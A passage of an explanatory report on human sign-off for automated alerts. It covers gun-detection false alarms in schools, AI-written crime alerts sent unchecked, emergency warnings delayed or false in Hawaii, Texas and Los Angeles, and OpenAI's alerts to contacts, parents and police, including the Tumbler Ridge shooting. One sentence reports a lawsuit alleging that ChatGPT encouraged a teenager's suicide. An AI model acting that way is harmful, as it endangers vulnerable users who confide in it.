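Written generally, if b is the base rate, s the share of real alerts that the reviewer passes and f the share of false alerts that she passes, then the share of outgoing alerts that are real is

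b·s ÷ (b·s + (1−b)·f)

Most of the alerts the reviewer passes on are false because so many false alerts reach her. For half of them to be real, she would have to pass fewer than one false alert in 200, instead of one in 50. If only one incoming alert in 1,000 showed a real gun and she still passed one false alert in 50, fewer than 5% of outgoing alerts would be real. The same reviewer can therefore look excellent in one school district and poor in another, depending on what share of the incoming alerts are real.

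The reviewer could also become stricter. Suppose she halves the share of false alarms she passes, to 1%, but as a result passes only 85% of alerts about real guns. Then 30% of the alerts she passes are real, but she stops three times as many real ones as before. Another option is to add a second reviewer who does not simply follow the first.

Under the previous section's rule for weighing review against delay, the case for review is still strong. Here 99.5% of alerts are wrong, and the reviewer stops 98% of those. If sending armed police to a harmless student does 100 units of harm and each check counts as one unit, review is worthwhile unless delaying a real alert does more than about 19,300 units of harm, or 193 times the harm of sending police to a harmless student. A two-minute delay might do that much harm if someone has started shooting, but is much less likely to if a camera shows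 a pistol in a pupil's waistband. This calculation leaves out the real alerts she wrongly stops, which a district would also need to weigh.

Police could consider the odds that an alert is false without ignoring it. A dispatcher could say that a camera system has flagged a possible weapon, that a reviewer could not rule it out, and that most such alerts turn out to be harmless. Officers would still go, but they might look at the photograph first. The base rate also affects whether a school keeps its detector. According to Direct Message News' *AI mistook a Doritos bag for a gun* (2026), one school in Pennsylvania switched off a rival system that had flagged binders and water bottles.

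### When the vendor's staff decide

ZeroEyes' design avoids the main fault at Kenwood because nobody outside the company receives an image until an employee has confirmed it, so a principal cannot act on an unconfirmed one. The check depends entirely on that employee, and if he confirms an image wrongly, the police are already on their way.

In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes' system mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The Washington Post reported that he had come in military costume for a themed dress-up day and was holding the instrument like a rifle. A ZeroEyes employee had looked at the image and passed it on. The company did not accept that this was an error. Sam Alaimo, one of its founders, said that sending the police had been better than not sending them.

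Alaimo's position is defensible on the image alone. Someone who sees a figure in uniform with a long dark object at the shoulder, and has a few seconds to decide, should probably pass the alert on. But someone on the school's staff would have known that it was a dress-up day and might have recognised the boy. The remote employee had no way to find out either of these things. The three officials in Baltimore County, by contrast, knew the school and took a couple of minutes instead of a few seconds.

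Vendors also have a reason to pass on doubtful images. Omnilert says its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. If a vendor's employee stops an image that shows a real gun, the company may be blamed for a death. If the employee passes on an image of a clarinet, the harm falls mostly on frightened children and the police. A school district bears more of the harm from both mistakes, so its staff should weigh them more evenly. That is a reason to give the district the final decision wherever it can staff the work at all hours, though many small districts can't. Baltimore County, with 165 schools, allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service alone, or about $5 per student.

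According to Undark, ZeroEyes says its system has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That total is little help in judging how well its staff review alerts without the number of false alarms they approved or of real guns the software missed.

Human reviewers cannot catch a gun that the software never flags. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before shooting himself. Omnilert's gun detection system was running but raised no alert. The company says that the gun was not visible to the cameras running its software, and that it has since advised schools to enable detection on every eligible camera. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit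 detection.

To reduce misses of this kind, a school has to change its cameras or lower the software's threshold, and a lower threshold will send more harmless objects to the reviewers.

### Alerts that go out before anyone checks

Citizen put speed ahead of prior review. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*, which draws on three sources, reports that AI wrote alerts and sent them to users before anyone checked them. Staff afterwards added context from later recordings or removed private information that users had already been shown. In one alert the AI turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident". Others included gory details, people's names and number plates.

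Some of these errors are easier to repair than others. A reader who sees "murder vehicle accident" may guess what happened, and a quick edit corrects the record for later readers. But a name sent out in an alert is as hard to take back as the family's identity in Eastmere's neighbourhood summary.

If a gas main has exploded, users nearby benefit from a message in the first minute, even a clumsy one, and an app that waits for an employee to read every radio call would often be late. But most of Citizen's errors were in details that nobody needed in the first minute. An app could immediately send just the kind of emergency and the nearest junction, and hold the description, names and plates until someone has read them. It would still need to check the kind of emergency, which can also be wrong, as when "murder" appears in place of "motor". The app could do this with little effort by using a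 fixed list of terms to hold any alert that mentions a killing or a shooting until a person has listened to the recording.

Correcting alerts after they go out also takes staff. 404 Media reports that Citizen had recently laid off more than a dozen unionised employees, and that some of its sources linked the layoffs to the growing use of AI and the transfer of work overseas. At about the same time, Citizen was entering a more formal partnership with New York City. Residents who know about the partnership may trust Citizen's alerts more than those of an app with no ties to the city.

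A quick reading of the text does little to catch errors like those made by CrimeRadar. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, reported in 2025 that the app had sent American residents false alerts about serious crimes. One alert was based on police radio traffic about "Shop with a Cop", a charity event at which officers take children shopping for presents. The software apparently transcribed "shop" as "shot", and the app warned residents that an officer had been shot. The company apologised for the distress its alerts had caused.

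The sentence the AI wrote from that transcript would have seemed plausible to an editor, since it was grammatical and police officers do get shot. She would have caught the mistake only by playing the recording or calling the police department. A reviewer for such an app therefore needs the audio beside the alert and half a minute to listen.

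## Public emergency warnings: sign-off when minutes count

Officials who warn the public of floods, fires and missiles may have only a few minutes for the whole process, whereas a crime app's reviewer can usually spare half a minute to play a recording. Governments have investigated in detail what happened when such warnings went wrong. In the cases from Hawaii, Texas and California, people made the decisions and ordinary software, not AI, sent the messages. These cases are still the best evidence on sign-off under time pressure, because a flood alert drafted by AI would need approval from the same duty officer and go out through the same software.

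### Hawaii: one officer, no second check

At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile; an officer at the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a drill for an attack. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives a minute-by-minute account for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks.

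The supervisor of the midnight shift ran an unannounced drill while the day shift was taking over. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the day officers, pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included "this is not a drill". The other officers understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal reported in a written statement hearing only that it was not a drill. That officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that also held the test messages, and clicked "yes" when the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

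The confirmation prompt was the only check. Its wording was the same for a test and a live alert, and it didn't show the alert text again. It was also useless against this kind of mistake, because an officer who believed a missile was coming would confirm the alert.

McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators on behalf of the FCC that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because nobody else on duty shared the mistake. That is convincing for that morning, but if the supervisor had played a recording without the word "exercise", a second officer in the same room might have believed it too. A second sign-off does little against a bad input that both people share. A call back to Pacific Command, which knew that nobody had launched anything, would have caught either kind of error.

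The FCC's final report recommended that more than one qualified person validate missile alerts, other high-impact alerts that reach a large share of the population, and all tests, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Hawaii's agency adopted a two-person rule.

The agency had also never planned for a false alarm. At 8:08 the watch centre learned that the alert was live, when the officer's own phone sounded. By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that it was false. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped equipment from repeating it but did not recall messages already on people's phones or tell anyone that they were safe. The agency posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, and the governor, who had not known his Twitter password, shared it four minutes later. Staff did not meet to discuss a correction through the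 alert systems until 8:27. They phoned FEMA, the federal emergency agency, got through on the second attempt, and took 45 seconds to agree on the message category. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, called the false alarm a cry of "wolf" that had damaged the credibility of alerts, which can be dangerous in a real emergency. The loss of credibility lasts longer than the 38-minute false alarm and is hard to measure.

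### Kerr County: approved in a minute, unsent for 40

The Guadalupe River flooded in Kerr County, Texas, in the early hours of 4 July 2025 and killed 108 people there, 37 of them children, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Kerr County officials detail response to deadly July 4 flood*. The approval step for the emergency alert reportedly took about a minute, yet the alert reached some people after the river had peaked.

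Recordings obtained by Texas Public Radio (2025) show that calls about rising water began at around 3 am. At 4:22 a volunteer fire chief asked the sheriff's dispatchers for a CodeRED, a mass alert to the phones of people who have signed up for it. A dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Sheriff Larry Leitha testified that a sergeant approved the alert one minute later, but that it did not go out for another 40 minutes (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

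Leitha's timeline, in KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025), partly explains the gap. At 4:24 a deputy heard children screaming in the river. Over the next 11 minutes the dispatch desk asked the state transport department for barricades, took calls from that department and the National Weather Service, and sent firefighters to children trapped in the water. The two dispatchers on duty handled more than 600 calls in the first few hours, according to Ligon in *Kerr County officials give timeline of emergency response to flooding*.

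Fortune (2025) reported that the sheriff and the emergency management coordinator admitted they were asleep when the flood first became apparent, and that the county's top elected official was out of town. This may help explain why nobody ordered a warning in the roughly 80 minutes between the first calls and 4:23. It doesn't explain the wait after 4:23, because a sergeant had the authority to approve the alert and used it.

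Press accounts report a longer delay. KSAT (2025) found that some residents of Hunt, the community the chief wanted to warn, received their first alert at 5:34, 72 minutes after the request. Good Morning America (2025) reported that the first alert came 90 minutes after the request and that some messages arrived after 10 am. Part of the difference may be the time between sending a message and receiving it. But CBS News reported from the recordings that the alert was still unsent at 5:11, about eight minutes after it went out by the sheriff's account. The sheriff's figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

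The approval took almost no time, but it split one job into a request, an approval and a transmission, and the transmission went back to the two dispatchers, the busiest people in the county. If the sergeant's approval had also sent the alert, the dispatchers would have had one less task.

### Los Angeles County: nobody sure who decides

In January 2025 Los Angeles County faced several fires at once, in winds that grounded its aircraft. The Eaton fire killed 19 people in and around Altadena, and the Palisades fire killed 12. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county's Board of Supervisors commissioned, found that county policies were "unclear and contradictory" about who had the authority to issue evacuation warnings and orders. The Office of Emergency Management, which sends the alerts, had 37 full-time staff. New York City's equivalent has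 more than 200, as one of the consultants pointed out in LAist's *After-Action Report Finds 'Outdated, Unclear and Contradictory' Alerts Hampered Eaton Fire Evacuations* (2025).

Each evacuation decision during the Palisades fire also passed through several people, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Fire and sheriff's officials picked the areas to evacuate and told an emergency management employee at the command post. That employee phoned or texted a colleague in the operations centre, who entered the areas in the alert software. Only four staff were trained to use the software.

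The worst delay was in the part of Altadena west of Lake Avenue, and its length is disputed. Firefighters in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders go out for the foothills from Altadena to La Cañada, but commanders did not recall this. The order for western Altadena went out at 3:25 am, about three and a half hours after the reported suggestion.

In May 2026 the consultants amended that passage of their full report, *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies*, because a separate investigation had found text messages from that night. The call between the field and the commanders took place at 11:23 pm, and the texts that followed at 11:30 and 11:32 named only two zones, both outside Altadena and already under evacuation orders. The texts do not confirm that the firefighters suggested Altadena on the call, but if they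 did, the gap was four hours.

The later timeline is more certain. According to Los Angeles County's summary of the review, firefighters reported over the radio at 2:18 am that the fire appeared to be moving west. Commanders heard this and began to consider new areas. At about 3:00 they told the emergency office to send the orders, and the alert went out 25 minutes later.

The separate investigation, by Citygate Associates for the fire department, concluded that commanders did not delay the order. According to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5:13 am, well after the order. But embers had flown ahead of the front, and their arrival mattered more to residents. The county's summary gives 12:55 am as the first validated report of a building on fire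 west of the avenue, two and a half hours before the order.

A state-commissioned investigation found that a paramedic squad in west Altadena reported burning buildings and embers falling "like snow", but the report never reached anyone running the response because the squad was not assigned to the fire (Los Angeles Times, *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades*, 2026).

In December 2026 the state auditor added a case in which one form of review, confirming a fire's location, delayed an alert. The fire department took more than 40 minutes to confirm where the fire was, and the alert to one group of Altadena zones went out over an hour after the department learned of a possible threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.'s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). The reviewers were trying to locate the fire at night, in smoke,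 without aircraft. An unnecessary evacuation also does harm, since it fills the roads and makes people slower to leave next time. But with a wind-driven fire this close, sending the alert without waiting for confirmation would very probably have been better.

MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that all 19 Eaton Fire deaths occurred in nine groups of zones that received alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. The auditors did not establish that late alerts caused any of the deaths.

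### Where the time went

| Message | Someone asked or knew | Someone approved | It went out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's correction | 8:09 am | About 8:31 am | 8:45 am |
| Kerr County's flood alert | 4:22 am | 4:23 am | About 5:03 am, by the sheriff's account |
| Order for western Altadena | 2:18 am | About 3:00 am | 3:25 am |

These delays add up to about 144 minutes, 79 of which came after someone had approved the message. The three failures show that a council can speed up its approvals and still warn people late, though they are too few to support conclusions about warnings in general. Kerr County needed more people, Los Angeles County needed a clear rule on who decides and quicker access to the software, and Hawaii needed a correction ready to send.

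AI-written alerts would not have removed most of these delays. They might have helped in Altadena, where emergency calls reported fire west of Lake Avenue from 10:50 pm. A system that read every call could have drafted an alert within minutes. But the county says none of the locations in those early calls are on the official list of damaged buildings. A commander would have had to judge a draft based on reports that nobody could verify, while smoke persisted and aircraft were still grounded.

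### Earthquake alerts that nobody reviews

Some warnings leave no time for a person to approve them. ShakeAlert, run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects an earthquake from the first ground motion and warns people before the strong shaking reaches them. The shaking travels at very roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so even people 180 miles away have less than a minute and a half.

On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts with instructions to drop, cover and hold on, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. A USGS geophysicist said it was probably the survey's first report of a wholly non-existent earthquake. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about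 harm from AI, lists the case, and The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) reported that California lawmakers wanted an explanation. The fault lay in sensors, data links and processing software, and nothing in the USGS's account suggests that a language model or similar system was involved.

According to USGS (2026), the system misread data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, one had malfunctioned, and one, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they were insufficient.

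Three of the five stations that agreed shared a single fault, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. A rule that releases an alert when several sensors agree should therefore count only sensors that cannot fail from the same cause. Eastmere's plan to release a flood message when a second gauge also rises works only if the two gauges have separate power supplies and data links.

Full automation still seems right for earthquake alerts, because a false alarm sends people under a table for a minute, while human review would use up most or all of the warning time. The false missile alert in Hawaii had people sheltering for 38 minutes, which is a much stronger reason to have a second person check an alert before it goes out.

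### Preparing the sign-off in advance

Officials can do much of the approval work before an emergency begins. If staff agree on the wording of a template weeks ahead, the duty officer has to check only the threat, the area and the instruction. This is a reason to let an AI system fill gaps in a fixed text rather than write a fresh message each time, which the officer would have to read in full.

Templates also have a drawback. Wiley found that Hawaii's ready-made messages made it easy to click through without paying attention to the text. The final screen should therefore show the whole message and what will happen, such as "send to 1,800 households in the Lower Wharf: move upstairs now", and a test should look nothing like a live alert. The FCC recommended specific wording in the prompt and separate environments for tests.

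Delegated authority means a written rule lets whoever is on duty sign without finding someone more senior. The rule should name a role, because a named person may be asleep, and should let the same person approve and send in one step. It should also say how many signatures each kind of message needs, since Hawaii's remedy would have made things worse in Kerr County. Suppose each of two officers answers within three minutes nine times in ten. A message that needs one particular officer will still be unsigned after three minutes 10% of the time, and one that needs both will be unsigned 19% of the time. If any two of five trained officers may sign, the figure falls below 0.1%, but only if their absences are unrelated, which they aren't at 4 am on a public holiday, when most of them will be asleep.

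It makes sense to base the number of signatures on how many people the message reaches and how much harm a false alarm would do. The FCC took this approach when it limited its advice on live alerts to those that affect a large share of the population. Eastmere already does this by adding a second person only for a full evacuation.

Automatic release at a measured threshold suits hazards that instruments can detect reliably. A county can also use another agency's warning as the threshold. CodeRED's maker told reporters that the system can work from National Weather Service warnings as well as manual alerts, and a county that set it up that way would not depend on a dispatcher being available. The threshold can be lower for milder messages. On the evening of the Eaton fire, Los Angeles County sent 12 zones an advisory to "be alert and monitor" about 40 minutes before the first evacuation orders.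 Software could automatically send a similar advisory to every zone downwind, while a person still decides whether to order an evacuation.

Someone must also check that an approved message has gone out. One zone in central Altadena never received its evacuation alert, which the county attributed to a system issue. The state auditor wants California's emergency office to verify through a second source that local agencies have sent their alerts, according to CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires*. In Hawaii, an officer happened to get this confirmation when the alert reached their own phone. A council could plan for this check by keeping a test phone in each zone and setting an alarm to sound in the control room if that phone doesn't receive the alert.

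A prepared correction needs its own template, its own signatory and the same channels as the original alert. Hawaii's agency has since written such templates. The correction should also be at least as hard to overlook as the alert, because people can miss a message that reaches them, as the principal of Kenwood High School did with a cancellation. It also needs a check before it goes out, because an all-clear sent during a real attack would bring people out of shelter. Hawaii's agency made that check quickly, speaking to Pacific Command by 8:10, so with a template ready it could probably have corrected the alert more than half an hour sooner. Where confirmation takes longer, the duty officer could immediately send a holding message saying that officials are checking the alert and that people should stay in shelter until they hear more.

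## Chatbot companies that alert families or police

When a chatbot company alerts a friend, a parent or the police about a user, it relies on what that person typed in private. The reviewer usually knows nothing else about the user and has to judge whether the words express a plan, a fantasy or temporary distress. A duty officer reviewing a flood alert, by contrast, can check it against a river gauge.

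### Telling a friend

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that lets adults choose someone to be notified if they may be about to harm themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person must accept the invitation within a week. Software then monitors the user's chats for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, the user sees a message saying that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggesting ways to start the conversation themselves. A small team of specially trained staff then reviews the situation. If they also judge it serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice by email, by text message or in the app.

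The sample notice in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* contains the user's name, a statement that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and a request that the contact reach out, but nothing from the chat. At Kenwood High School, by contrast, the principal received a picture that strongly prompted her to act. A trusted contact has nothing to interpret and only needs to reach out, and if the reviewers were wrong, the usual result is an awkward phone call.

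OpenAI notifies a user's contact only after a person has reviewed the chat, and it aims to finish the review in under an hour. Someone in immediate danger may not have an hour, and the help page warns that the feature is not an emergency service. ChatGPT still points users to helplines during the review.

OpenAI says staff will not review a conversation for this feature unless the user has seen the warning message. A user who sees it may ring their contact before the reviewers finish, which is the feature's purpose. But someone who doesn't want help may use the time to remove the contact or stop typing. The warning still seems right for a voluntary feature, since fewer people would enrol if they expected secret reports.

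Its main limit is that it protects only people who set it up beforehand. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, took her own life in early 2025, and her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. Her family, best friend and therapist had not known how bad things were, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. A notice to any of them might have helped, but she would have had to choose someone to receive it while she was confiding in nobody.

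### Telling a parent

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents earlier, in September 2025. They cover teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and the parent cannot read the chats. OpenAI first promised to send these alerts within hours. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, its head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content first and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. This target is stricter than the one for Trusted Contact because the hour starts when the teenager sends the message, so it includes the time the software takes to flag it.

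Outside testers found that the alerts often did not arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts. Its testers used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that no parent account received an alert. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that four alerts did arrive in wider testing, all for accounts with longer histories. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

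OpenAI disputes this. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for three hours before alerts can go out, and it says most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The institute replied that only some of its accounts fell within the three hours. OpenAI also suggested that a technical fault might have delayed messages.

The test can't show at which step the alerts failed. The software may have missed the messages, staff may have read them and decided against an alert, or the link between accounts may not have been working yet. Each fault needs a different fix, and only OpenAI has the records to identify which one occurred. If alerts do depend on a long history, that rule makes sense for vague signs of low mood but is a poor one for a 14-year-old who states a plan on the first day.

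The system can also miss teenagers. They have little reason to link an account to a parent's, and the institute's testers found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13. A parent who gets no alert therefore can't conclude that nothing is wrong. Alerting parents is also risky, because a parent may be causing the distress, and a reviewer who sees only the chat may not be able to tell.

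California's Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, includes requirements for parental alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI also reports some users to the police, without their agreement. The best-known case is one in which it decided not to.

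In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one lawsuit, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). According to press accounts, about a dozen employees then reviewed the case, and some wanted to tell the police. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's rule in 2025 allowed staff to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet this standard, and OpenAI closed the account without contacting the police.

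According to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then went to her former school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant and injured around two dozen others before killing herself.

After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for catching banned users who came back had missed her. OpenAI gave the second account to the police.

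Sixteen days after the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not identified "credible or imminent planning" in June, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (2026). OpenAI had since loosened its standard for police referrals, so that a case could qualify even if the user never mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. She wrote that the company would refer the June account to the police if it discovered it today. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" and said that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds.

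In March the mother of two girls who were at the school filed a claim in British Columbia, alleging that moderators had identified an imminent risk and that leaders had declined to alert the police (Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). Seven families sued in the United States in April. On 2 September, 30 more people who were present filed complaints in San Francisco. They alleged for the first time that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, had overruled the investigators.

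British Columbia filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September. The main allegations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), are that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that leaders did not act on the recommendation. The province wants to recover its costs, including those of rebuilding the school, and wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence. Before the province sued, Lee (2026) wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that its legal theory was new and the obstacles were real.

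Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision. Kwon also denied that public relations played a role, and said the investigators report to him.

### Who decided, and by what standard

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the reviewers saw the danger signs, but the standard and the people who applied it ruled out sending a message. A better detector or a faster review would probably have changed nothing. In Kerr County, by contrast, a sergeant approved the alert but it was then delayed, and at Kenwood the cancellation did not reach the officers in the cars.

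The standard had two parts, and the second, imminence, was harder to meet. Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call, since a dispatcher has to decide whether to send a car right away. But the attack came almost eight months after the flag, so even someone who had correctly predicted it in June might have had to conclude that it was not imminent. A company that checks only for emergencies has no way to handle a serious threat that isn't imminent.

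A company can take steps between closing an account and calling the police, such as alerting parents. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Van Rootselaar was 17 in June 2025, but parental controls did not exist yet. Closing an account cuts off one source of help with an attack, but reviewers also lose track of the person they were worried about unless the company recognises the user's next account.

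O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its standard "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have reread the cases it had recently declined to report and found one that now qualified. Any organisation that loosens a reporting threshold should reread its recently declined cases, starting with those that divided its reviewers.

More than a year after the decision, the two sides still disagree in public about who made it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software flags a chat and trained staff read it in context, then dismiss it, act on the account or escalate it. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The post says "we notify law enforcement" but doesn't specify who makes that decision.

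Tumbler Ridge is a strong reason for companies to record a decision not to send an alert as carefully as an approval, including the reason and the names of those who disagreed. The rule should also set out what happens when trained reviewers want to report and a manager doesn't. One option is to send the case to a clinician or former police officer outside the company, who has no stake in its reputation. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, goes further and argues for mandatory reporting. Marple told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who profit from them.

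Managers have a proper role in these decisions. They may know privacy law better than the staff who review chats, and staff who read violent chats all day may come to overrate the danger. It is also easy to judge the June decision by what happened in February. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the same staff urged a report about someone who then did nothing violent. As of late February, the company had not shown the chats to the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, so outsiders couldn't judge how clear the warning signs were.

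### The case against a lower threshold

A lower threshold would catch more people like Van Rootselaar but also send police to many people who would never have hurt anyone, because real plots are very rare among the billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

How low it should go depends on what a false report does to its subject. Let q be the chance that a threat is real, B the average harm that a report of a real threat prevents, and C the harm that a report does to a harmless person. Reporting does more good than harm if q·B > (1−q)·C, or

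q > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose an attack does 500 units of harm and the police can prevent one in five of those they hear about, so that B, the average harm prevented by reporting a real attacker, is 100 units. If a false report leads to a polite visit that does 1 unit of harm, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. If it leads to weeks in a cell, which does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 17%. These numbers are invented, and a reviewer probably couldn't tell a 1% risk from a 17% one by reading a chat. But a company can't set a sensible threshold without knowing how the police will respond, which varies between countries and even between towns.

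A referral to police can have serious consequences for the user. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody. He was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the child's life or led to the detention of a man who would never have acted on what he typed.

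The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, it is a serious fault in the referral, because a violent sentence written in answer to a neutral question means something different from the same sentence in a story the chatbot was helping to write. A trusted contact doesn't need the transcript because the notice only requests a phone call, but investigators who may lock someone up need both sides of the conversation.

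The broader objection is privacy. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and some would stop if they expected a stranger to read their messages and call the police. The company would then miss the warning signs, and the user might lose their only source of suggestions to call a helpline. We don't know how many people would stop, but those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to. OpenAI's alerts to friends and parents share less information and require less of the recipient, so there is good reason to use them first when there is time.

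The objection is strongest for people who may harm only themselves. A police officer at the door, possibly armed, can frighten someone in crisis and make things worse. OpenAI's published rule for police reports covers harm to others. For teenagers, however, its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) allowed for "potentially involving law enforcement" in rare cases of acute distress. That seems defensible only if nobody closer to the teenager can reach them in time.

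Supporters of a lower threshold can fairly reply that reporting someone to the police is not the same as arresting them. The police may know about earlier calls to the same address or guns in the house, which can help them assess a chat that looked ambiguous to a reviewer in California. This argument is sound where the police check such information carefully, which is why a named contact in each police force matters. After the attack, OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts of this kind.

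### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little over two a day. It wrote in the same post that these referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

As Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't say in the post which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the Brazilian farmer. The dates in the farmer's case imply he was arrested around 20 June, so his referral came before the third quarter and cannot be among the 200.

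The figure also leaves out cases that reviewers escalated but the company declined to report, which would have included Tumbler Ridge. Without the number of declined cases, nobody can tell whether a rise from 100 to 200 referrals means that the standard is looser, that more users are making threats or that the software has improved. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does give exact figures on related matters, including 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation.

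OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has not committed to any particular measures. The report would be much more useful if it included the declined cases and an outside expert reread a sample of them.

OpenAI's referral rule has had far more public scrutiny than its competitors' rules. In late February Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about how they escalate threats, although he intended to. These companies' announcements mostly concern families and age limits. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* reports that Meta will notify parents if their child discusses self-harm with its chatbot, and that Anthropic requires users to enter a birth date showing that they are over 18. An adults-only rule reduces the need for alerts to parents, but a company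 still has to decide what to do when an 18-year-old writes about shooting people.

Eby wants every company in Canada to meet the same minimum reporting threshold. This would stop a company from attracting users by promising to report less. Legislators, rather than company executives, would decide how to balance missed attacks against false reports, and they could consult the police, clinicians and privacy regulators first. A common threshold would not pass information between companies, so someone banned by one could still open an account with another in minutes, and the second company's reviewers would not know about the first company's concerns.

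## Review before publication

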